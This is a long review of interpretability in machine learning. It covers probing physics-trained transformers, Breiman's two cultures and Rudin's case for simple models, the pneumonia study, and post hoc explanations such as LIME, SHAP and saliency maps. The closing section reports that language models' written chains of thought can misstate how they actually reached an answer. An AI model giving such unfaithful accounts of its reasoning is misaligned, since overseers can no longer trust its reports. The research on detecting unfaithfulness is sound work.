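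Internò and colleagues did not fully recover Newton's law either. Symbolic regression on the probe's output produced 1/r² plus a leftover term involving the distance and the sun's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². Among the real planets, the correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the estimated forces for Uranus were off by about 70%.

They support their method with a mathematical bound. Leaving out a small term for the length of the time step, it states that

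probe error ≤ C₁ × prediction error + C₂ × (curvature)² × spread of the states

The probe error is the average squared error in estimating how much a physical quantity changes in one step. Curvature measures how far the quantity departs from a linear function of the state, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The idea is that a network that predicts the next position accurately must represent the planet's movement, and a linear probe can convert that movement into any quantity that depends nearly linearly on position. Gravitational force has fairly high curvature, so the bound is weaker for forces than for simpler quantities.

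The bound also makes a successful probe weaker evidence that the network contains a law. If good prediction alone makes many quantities readable, finding one of them does not show that it has a special role in the network's calculation. Vafa and colleagues had given a similar reason for not relying on standard probes, which cannot identify which of several readable descriptions the network uses. Their test measures whether the network uses a description when it learns something new. A network could fail that test and still represent forces, so the two sets of results are less contradictory than they seem.

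### Information that is present but not used

Suppose a network receives the pairs (2, 6) and (5, ?) from a line through the origin and has to fill in the missing number. It could divide 6 by 2 to get the slope, 3, and multiply by 5. It could also divide 5 by 2 to get 2.5, and multiply by 6. Both methods give 15, but only the first uses the slope. To test whether a network uses the slope, researchers can change the internal numbers that seem to represent it. If the network does use it, changing those numbers to represent a slope of 4 should change the output to 20.

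In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) made this kind of intervention one of four criteria for saying that a network uses a method. The other three are that the method's intermediate values can be read from the network, that networks in which they are easier to read perform better, and that these values account for most of the variation in some part of the network.

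Kantamneni and colleagues applied the criteria to 25 small transformers that predicted the motion of a mass on a frictionless spring. The intermediate values of three numerical methods were all readable to some extent from the networks' internal states, with R² values of up to 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84. The researchers then replaced part of each network's internal state with a version rebuilt from one method's values alone. The best-supported method multiplies position and velocity by a table of four numbers to get their exact next values. With this method, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing. Only 11 did so with each of the other methods, and their errors were much larger. The researchers suspect that the other methods' values were readable only as by-products. With friction added, the evidence for all three methods was much weaker.

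Liu et al. and Internò et al. read forces from their networks, but did not change the represented force to see whether the predicted orbit would change accordingly. This experiment would most directly show whether a network uses forces to predict orbits.

### Recovering the law from real planets

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues did recover Newton's law from real observations. They used 30 years of NASA data on the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all.

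Their network had a connection for each of the 465 pairs of bodies. For each pair, a small network took in the displacement between the bodies and a trainable number for each body, and produced three numbers that acted as a force. By design, the network applied this force to the two bodies in opposite directions, as Newton's third law requires. It then divided the total force on each body by that body's trainable number. This number served as the mass, since acceleration is force divided by mass under Newton's second law. The researchers also rotated the data at random during training so that the network would not favour any direction.

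Once the network was trained, the researchers ran PySR on the part that produced the forces. They allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, whereas Vafa and colleagues had also allowed sines, cosines and exponentials. PySR tried more than a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law. The masses the network had learned were off by an average of 9.1%. When the researchers replaced that part of the network with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%.

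The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from, whose forecasts began to drift after several months. The network contained only an approximation of the law. The search favoured short formulas and so removed errors that the network had learned.

Lemos and colleagues say they could not have done this without building in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that space has no preferred direction. Beisbart's phrase "explanation in, explanation out" refers to this case, but the researchers did not tell the network how force depends on distance or what the masses were. Both came from the data.

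Beisbart adds that the search showed only that certain numbers in the network closely matched the values of gravitational forces. A person had to interpret those numbers as forces. This was easy because the researchers had designed that part of the network to produce forces and knew where to look. A linear probe requires even more advance knowledge, since someone has to supply the true values of the quantity it looks for. Liu and colleagues list this as a limit of their own work, because no such values would be available for a law that nobody knows yet.

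Testing networks on known laws is still useful. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the reasoning behind the orbit experiment is that scientists have more reason to trust a network on unsolved problems if it does well where the underlying reality is known. Vafa told MIT that, by this standard, "there seems to be a long way to go" even for basic mechanics.

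## Must accuracy be paid for in interpretability?

When Liu and colleagues compared networks trained on orbits, the network whose forces were easier to read predicted less accurately. Many researchers expect models that people can follow to make worse predictions in general. The evidence depends heavily on the kind of data. The loss of accuracy is often small for tables of meaningful quantities, such as patients' ages and blood pressures, but seems to be much larger for images and language.

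### From two cultures to a chart

The classic statement of the trade-off is in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), where the statistician Leo Breiman divided the field into two cultures. Data modellers assume that the data came from a particular random process, often a linear formula plus noise, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman placed 98% of statisticians in the first culture and complained that their conclusions were about the model's mechanism rather than nature's.

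Breiman thought that accurate algorithmic models were usually hard to understand, and called this conflict the Occam dilemma. His main examples were decision trees and random forests. A decision tree makes a prediction by applying one test to a case at a time. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. When he showed Colorado judges a tree of the causes of court delays, one judge immediately recognised a district that had been needlessly slow. A random forest combines the votes of perhaps a hundred trees, each grown with some random variation. Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

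Breiman backed these grades with error rates on new cases:

| Data | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

A single tree was about one percentage point less accurate than the forest for diabetes, where even the forest was wrong a quarter of the time. The gap was much larger for letters and digits, which people can read almost without error.

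Fifteen years later, DARPA, the US defence research agency, described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals. A well-known chart from the programme ranks methods on both qualities, with deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees at the opposite end. The chart plots no data, and its axes have no units. Gunning, who managed the programme, and Aha call it a "notional graph" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). Results like Breiman's could have supported part of it, but nobody had measured explainability or compared all these methods on the same problems.

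### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the chart as an example of blind belief in the trade-off. Rudin considers it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin finds that networks and forests often do no better than much simpler models on well-prepared, structured data with meaningful variables, such as a table with columns for age and past loans.

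Part of the evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the methods differed by at most 1%. Readable models brought larger gains because power engineers could inspect them and point out mistakes in the data. After several rounds of correction, the most accurate models that Rudin's team found were sparse, meaning they used few variables. A benchmark with fixed data cannot measure the gain from such corrections. But a complex model can also use the corrected data, so the project is a stronger argument for using readable models while improving the data than for choosing one as the final model.

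Rudin has other reasons for avoiding black boxes in high-stakes decisions. If a second model explains the first, the two must disagree somewhere, or the second could replace the first. Staff then have two models to check for errors. They also struggle to adjust a black box's score for missing facts, because they cannot see which facts it already includes. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. For predicting new arrests, a list of three rules was as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use.

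### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Breiman also noticed that very different models often predict about equally well. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear formula, and many of these formulas may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same incident. He used it to warn against inferring nature's mechanism from a single formula. Rudin and colleagues use the same effect to argue that simple, accurate models are likely to exist.

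Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a family of models as every model f in the family for which

error of f ≤ error of the best model + θ

Both errors are measured on the training data, and θ is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the family that is in the set.

The argument begins with noise, which here means that cases with the same recorded inputs can have different outcomes. Two borrowers with identical records may fare differently because one of them loses a job. Suppose model A is wrong on 5% of cases and model B on 10%, and someone then flips 30% of the yes-or-no outcomes at random. A model that was wrong on a share e of the cases is now wrong on a share

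0.7e + 0.3(1 − e) = 0.3 + 0.4e

because a flip turns a right answer into a wrong one and a wrong answer into a right one. A's error rises to 32% and B's to 34%, so the gap between them shrinks from five points to two. In a test on 1,000 cases, chance typically shifts each error rate by about 1.5 points, so the test may not reveal which model is better.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how noise can lead an analyst to choose a simpler model. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors, which is p(1 − p) for an error rate p. For model A, this variance rises from about 0.05 to 0.22. The paper proves a bound on how much worse a good model can do on new data than on its training data. The bound's main term grows with the square root of the largest variance among the good models, so an increase of this size would roughly double that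 term. An analyst who sees a model do worse on new cases will usually switch to a simpler family, such as trees with fewer splits. In experiments that added noise to four real datasets, a standard selection procedure did choose shallower trees. The paper also found, on 19 datasets, that simpler families tend to have larger Rashomon ratios.

The next step is to show that a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. Suppose that in a family of 100,000 models, 1,000 are good and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random selection, the chance that none of them is good is only about 0.5%. If only 100 models were good, about 5,156 would have to be simple for the chance to be that low.

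Simple models are not a random selection, so Semenova, Rudin and Parr also use a more realistic condition, that every complex model has a simple model close to it. A shallow tree, for example, may give nearly the same outputs as a deep one. Under this condition, if the good models fill a large enough region, at least one of them must be simple. They acknowledge that nobody can verify whether a simple model will be among the best on new data, but they suggest checking indirectly by running several very different methods on the dataset. If the methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and searching for a simple model is worth the effort.

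Accurate small trees used to be hard to find. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, notes that Breiman's single trees came from CART, a 1984 program that chooses questions by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Newer programs can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes. Part of the gap in Breiman's results may therefore reflect how people built trees at the time rather than a limit on what trees can do.

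The argument from noise is most convincing for small datasets. Noise shrinks the advantage of a better model and makes it harder to detect, but does not remove it. In a test on a million cases, chance shifts an error rate by only about 0.05 points, so the two-point gap between A and B would be obvious.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for seven types of model that predict who will default on a loan. The data were credit histories that the company FICO had released for a competition to explain black boxes. The models' accuracies ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%. The most accurate was a readable model that adds up separate risk factors, while an eight-layer network reached 72.2%. A single tree with seven possible endpoints reached about 72%, and a computer found it in 8.1 seconds.

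These models rely on different information, which their accuracy does not reveal. When the researchers scrambled an external risk score, the error measure rose by 18% for boosted trees, which add up many small trees, but by only 1% for the additive model. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised it by 23% for logistic regression, a weighted sum that the model converts into a probability, and hardly at all for the additive model. If the supplier changed how it calculates the external score, the boosted trees' error would probably rise the most.

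D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on data held back for testing. They found that such models can behave very differently in use. Breiman had seen underspecification on a small scale when he trained the same small network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

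Underspecification leaves room for a simple model, but it also means a good test score is not enough to identify a safe one. People who can read a model are more likely to notice that it relies on something that may change.

### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

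The researchers nevertheless decided against using the networks on patients. A separate rule-based model had learned the misleading pattern described earlier, that asthma lowers the risk of death. The team knew how to correct a network for asthma, but not what other dangerous patterns it might contain. They chose logistic regression instead, because they could see and change the weight on asthma.

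Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients and 46 variables. They used a generalised additive model, which has the form

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Training fits a curve for each variable, which a doctor can plot to see how the risk changes with that variable. The model adds the values from these curves, and a formula converts the total into a probability. An extended version includes terms for pairs of variables, which a doctor can view as coloured maps. For pneumonia, it used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The researchers also used a much larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

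| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable models were the most accurate for pneumonia and about as accurate as boosted trees for readmission. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset. That would put them at about 0.86, roughly level with the best additive model.

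The additive model had learned the asthma pattern too, but a doctor could remove it by deleting one term or redrawing its graph. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on this work, adds that the network from the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed them because the rule-based model contained no rules about them.

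Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC on these records, because the pattern holds in them, but the corrected model would still be safer for deciding whom to admit. Measuring the trade-off only on past records can therefore overstate what a hospital loses by choosing the readable model.

### Tabular benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are additive models of the kind that Caruana and colleagues used. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares them with LightGBM and XGBoost, two leading programs for boosted trees, on 40 datasets. EBMs had the highest average AUC, at 0.9188, followed by LightGBM at 0.9174 and XGBoost at 0.9168. But the lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, EBMs and LightGBM were practically tied, averaging about 0.908 and 0.909. Three models that were more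 compact averaged 0.007 to 0.014 below EBMs.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which was also used in the orbit experiments, were among the best at predicting quantities. Methods that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train.

Complex models are sometimes more accurate than interpretable ones. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) reports that scorecards with at most 82 parameters predicted deaths in intensive care more accurately than existing risk scores, but less accurately than random forests with about a million parameters.

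A newer challenge comes from tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance, in some cases on artificial tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, the network fills in the missing labels without changing its weights. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a continuously updated benchmark that includes both EBMs and models of this type. It has 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the strongest version of the company's model ranks first of 89 entries on TabArena and beats RealMLP, the best model outside the foundation group, in 96% of comparisons. RealMLP is also a neural network, and EBMs rank below it.

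Tabular foundation models have therefore reopened a gap in the rankings, but a win rate does not show how wide the gap is. A model with an AUC of 0.851 on every dataset would win every comparison with one that scored 0.850. TabArena's Elo ratings have the same limitation, since a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%, whatever the size of each win. A bank or hospital would need to know the difference in errors to decide whether a network with 220 million weights is worth using.

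Prior Labs also reports a benchmark with harder conditions, such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training data. Carefully tuned conventional networks still perform best there on large datasets and on data split by group or time. But these networks are no easier to interpret than TabPFN, so their success does not support the case for interpretable models.

The results are hard to reconcile with Rudin's claim in 2025 that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. TabArena's datasets come from real applications, and its curators excluded data generated by a fixed formula. A network that wins 96% of the time has a consistent advantage, though that advantage may be too small to matter. Rudin maintained this position in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, arguing that data on loans, criminal risk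 and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support a black box's complexity.

### When a readable form is too large to read

Lipton's warning about linear formulas with thousands of terms also applies to trees and additive models. Rudin and colleagues note that any collection of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. Merging three trees with eight endpoints each can produce one with 512, and merging fifty would usually produce one that nobody could read. A large tree can therefore be exactly as accurate as the black box it replaces without being any easier to understand.

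The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues had thousands of variables. A doctor could examine the terms that contributed most to one patient's score, but could hardly study every curve. Benchmarks that class all additive models as interpretable don't account for this difference. The compact models in the comparison on 40 datasets are easier for a person to understand as a whole, and they lost about one point of AUC.

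### Images, sound and language

The Rashomon argument depends on noise that photographs lack. As Rudin observes, a picture of a chair always contains a chair, whereas two patients with the same records may have different outcomes. When labels are this reliable, a better model's advantage is easy to detect, and fewer models may come close to the best. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate image and language tasks.

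The inputs are also harder to interpret individually. Age means the same thing for every patient, but a given pixel may show part of a cat in one photograph and part of a sofa in another. Individual measurements in a sound recording have the same problem. An additive model of a small CIFAR10 photograph would have 3,072 curves, which would be easy to plot but almost useless for recognising a cat. Breiman's digits give an early indication of how much accuracy an interpretable model can lose on such inputs. A single tree misclassified 17.1% of them, compared with 5.1% for a neural network that engineers had designed for the task.

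Words change one another's effect. Suppose a model gives each word a score and calls a film review favourable if the total is above zero. "Good" then needs a positive score and "bad" a negative one. But "not" would need a negative score to make "not good" unfavourable and a positive score to make "not bad" favourable, so no set of scores can classify both phrases correctly. Adding terms for pairs of words would solve this case, but longer sentences would require terms for a huge number of combinations.

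Some researchers instead design networks around human concepts. Such a network might first estimate a bird's wing colour, beak shape and other listed properties from a photograph, then use only those estimates to name the species. A birdwatcher can check the estimates and correct any that are wrong.

How much accuracy the network loses depends on what the list leaves out. Suppose two equally common species share every listed property and together make up 10% of the photographs. Even if the network estimates every property perfectly, it can only guess between the two, so it will misname about 5% of all the birds. An ordinary network might tell them apart by feather texture. Adding texture to the list could remove the loss, but someone would have to know that it matters and label it in the training photographs. The designers could also let the network pass unlabelled information to the final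 stage, which might restore the accuracy but would make the decision harder to follow.

Rudin holds that such designs can make an image network interpretable in some ways without any loss of accuracy. This is plausible for identifying birds, because experts have already named most of the properties that distinguish species. It is less likely where a network succeeds by using properties that nobody has named.

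## Can an explanation be added to a finished model?

Someone who needs an accurate image or language model usually has to accept a network that nobody can interpret. Post hoc methods try to explain such a network after training. Most of them explain one output at a time, and several require only running the network on chosen inputs. The explanation should be faithful, meaning it matches what the model computes. People cannot judge faithfulness from the explanation alone, because a clear and plausible explanation can still be wrong about the model.

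### A simple formula near one case

One of the best-known methods is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It fits an interpretable model to the network's behaviour near a single input. According to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), the program samples inputs near that one, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula with few terms to the results. Input features with large weights in that formula count as important for the prediction.

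In the small forecasting network, the slope of a local explanation depends on what counts as "close". The network forecast 2.4 degrees from today's 4 degrees and yesterday's 2. If today's figure stays at 4 and yesterday's varies between 1 and 3, the forecasts lie exactly on a line with a slope of −0.4. If yesterday's samples are −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees, the best-fitting line has a slope of −0.3, because the second unit switches on at the warm end. With −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10 degrees, the slope is about −0.19. Each line fairly summarizes the network over its own range, but somebody has to choose the range. LIME also samples at random, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different weights.

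When LIME explains a classifier, it fits its linear formula to a probability, and the formula can predict impossible values. If the probability is 0.9 and an input has a weight of 0.2, the formula predicts 1.1 when that input rises by one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses two remedies. One is to fit the formula to the score that the network later converts into a probability, but the weights would then no longer measure changes in the probability. The other is to keep the formula's outputs between 0 and 1, but it would then no longer be linear and its weights would be harder to interpret.

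### Dividing the output among the inputs

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, starts from a baseline, such as an average case, and divides the difference between the model's output and the baseline output among the inputs. It uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

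Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when input i switches from its baseline to its actual value, with the inputs switching one at a time in random order.

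Two models, AND and OR, each take two inputs that are either 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while OR outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Both models output 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (1, 1). When the inputs are switched on one at a time, AND's output rises by 1 with whichever input is switched on second, and OR's rises by 1 with whichever is switched on first. An input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the two orders, so it is 0.5 for each input in both models.

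When both inputs are on, AND and OR give them identical Shapley values, but turning off one input changes the output of AND from 1 to 0 and leaves the output of OR at 1. An input's Shapley value therefore does not show whether that input was necessary for the output.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. They also commonly fill in the missing inputs with values from other training cases. This can create combinations that never occur, such as a retired applicant aged 19, and the explanation then partly reflects how the model treats those combinations.

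### Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its importance for the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if only that pixel changed slightly. Back-propagation computes the gradient for every pixel in one sweep. Other methods modify it in various ways:

- *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
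- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, often a black one, and multiplies it by the pixel's distance from the baseline.
- *SmoothGrad* averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back through the network.
- *Grad-CAM* uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark whole regions.

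A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. When that change is as small as possible, it is what Barceló and colleagues call a "minimum change." For example, the small network's forecast would have been 2.0 instead of 2.4 if today's figure had been 3.5 instead of 4, or if yesterday's had been 3 instead of 2. Counterfactuals also distinguish AND from OR. When both inputs are 1, changing either one alone reverses the output of AND, but both must change to reverse the output of OR.

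Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered input, so it needs no approximation. This is why lawyers have taken an interest in counterfactuals for refused loans. But each one covers a single alternative, and there are often many. The smallest change that alters the result may be useless to the person concerned, such as being five years younger. In a photograph, it may be noise that no one can see. A counterfactual also describes only the model. In the pneumonia study, one would have correctly shown that having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, even though asthma didn't protect anyone.

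### Maps that survive random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared each new map with the original. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large image network, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or clothing.

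Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, produced the same maps even when every weight was random. Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM alone did change. Results for integrated gradients and gradient × input were mixed. In their maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the pixel values lost their correlation with the original map almost at once.

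An outline can survive even when the weights are random because the method multiplies the gradients by the input. Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 0, 1, 1 and 0. If the trained network's gradients are 0.5, −2, 1 and 3, the products are 0, −2, 1 and 0. If random weights give gradients of −1, 1.5, −1 and 2, the products are 0, 1.5, −1 and 0. The signs are reversed, but a map that shows only strength highlights the two middle pixels both times. A viewer sees the shape of the object and may assume that the network relied on it.

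In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, much as Zhang and colleagues had done, and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. The two look very similar.

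Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by this test. Maps score better the more they change, so pure noise would score well. They also note that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer may barely alter the output. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images to see which ones affected the output, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient or integrated gradients.

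Their criticism weakens the test as a way to choose the best method, but a map that stays the same when every layer is random still cannot help anyone find out what the network learned in training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

### When methods disagree

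Different methods can give different accounts of the same output, even for the small forecasting network. Suppose the baseline is a pair of days at the seasonal normal, (0, 0), for which the network forecasts 0. With only today's figure switched on, it forecasts 3.2, and with only yesterday's, 1.0. The explanations of the 2.4 forecast are then:

| Method | Today's figure | Yesterday's figure |
|---|---|---|
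| Gradient, or LIME with a narrow range | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| SHAP | 2.3 | 0.1 |

SHAP gives yesterday's warmth a small positive share, while the other methods give it a negative one. All of these results are correct. The gradient measures how the forecast would change if yesterday had been slightly warmer. SHAP averages over two comparisons, and in one of them, today's figure is 0 and a warm yesterday raises the forecast. The difference becomes a problem when a user reads both numbers as answers to the question "did yesterday's warmth raise the forecast?"

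Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The participants compared the top five to ten inputs, their order and their signs. They mostly ignored differences in the size of the scores, which they did not consider comparable. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

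Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of how far two explanations agree. One is feature agreement, which is 3/5 if two explanations each list five top inputs and have three in common. They used the measures to compare six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

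*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. For example, AND and OR have smooth versions, xy and x + y − xy. Integrated gradients and SHAP both assign 0.5 to each input in both functions, so the two methods agree perfectly but give the same explanation for different models.

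### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that failures of this kind are general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite as a reason to trust them.

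A model with one input illustrates the problem. A lender's model gives a score of 0.5 to an applicant with savings of 10,000, and a score of 0 at the baseline of zero savings. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5. In model A, the score rises steadily with savings, including beyond 10,000. In model B, it climbs to 0.8 at 7,000 and then falls, passing 0.5 at 10,000. The explanation is the same for both models, even though saving more would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B.

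Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 0.5 answers "save more" 70% of the time. The user is then right 70% of the time if the model is A and 30% of the time if it is B. These rates add up to 100%, as they would for someone who guessed without looking at the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total. This holds for any two local behaviours the user wants to tell apart, provided the family of models is rich enough, as moderately large ReLU networks are.

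An attribution of zero is no more reliable. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, both Shapley values are zero, even though turning off either input changes the output from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

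The theorem concerns the worst case, so these methods might still work better on the networks that people train in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They found the true answers by varying the input across a range around its actual value and running the network each time. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

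As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same procedure that supplied the true answers. Someone who wants to know whether a network relies on a watermark in an X-ray can alter the watermark and run the network again. For a ten-pixel watermark and a network whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The method is slow, and the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs under study, but it answers the question directly.

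### Explanations for a stated purpose

Rudin objects that a second model which explains the first must be wrong about it somewhere. That matters less if the user's question is narrow. A forecaster who asks only about days when unit A alone is active can rely on the small network's first formula, although it is wrong on other days. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* also gives explanations a limited role, as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model.

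Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether added explanations could help people spot a flawed classifier. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning, then added LIME explanations that highlighted the snow. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations exposed the flaw without describing the whole classifier. But the researchers had planted a single, visible flaw, and they did not ask the students to judge a good classifier.

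Krishna and colleagues cite two less encouraging studies. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists poorly understood the standard tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. An explanation seems to help most when someone has a definite suspicion and can test it by changing the input.

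### Explanations in a model's own words

Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences. Developers train reasoning models to write a *chain of thought*, a text that works through a problem in steps before the final answer. Unlike a LIME formula, this text can be part of the calculation. If a model writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it can use both numbers in the next line. But the written steps may not be the ones that determined the answer. For example, researchers who traced the internal steps of one language model found that it described the schoolbook method of addition after it had added by a different method.

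*Faithfulness* here means that the written steps match the model's actual reasoning. Researchers cannot easily read that reasoning, so they look for signs of faithfulness in the model's behaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one approach, in which researchers cut the written steps short, insert mistakes or paraphrase them. If the answer stays the same after they remove the second half of the steps, the model did not need that half.

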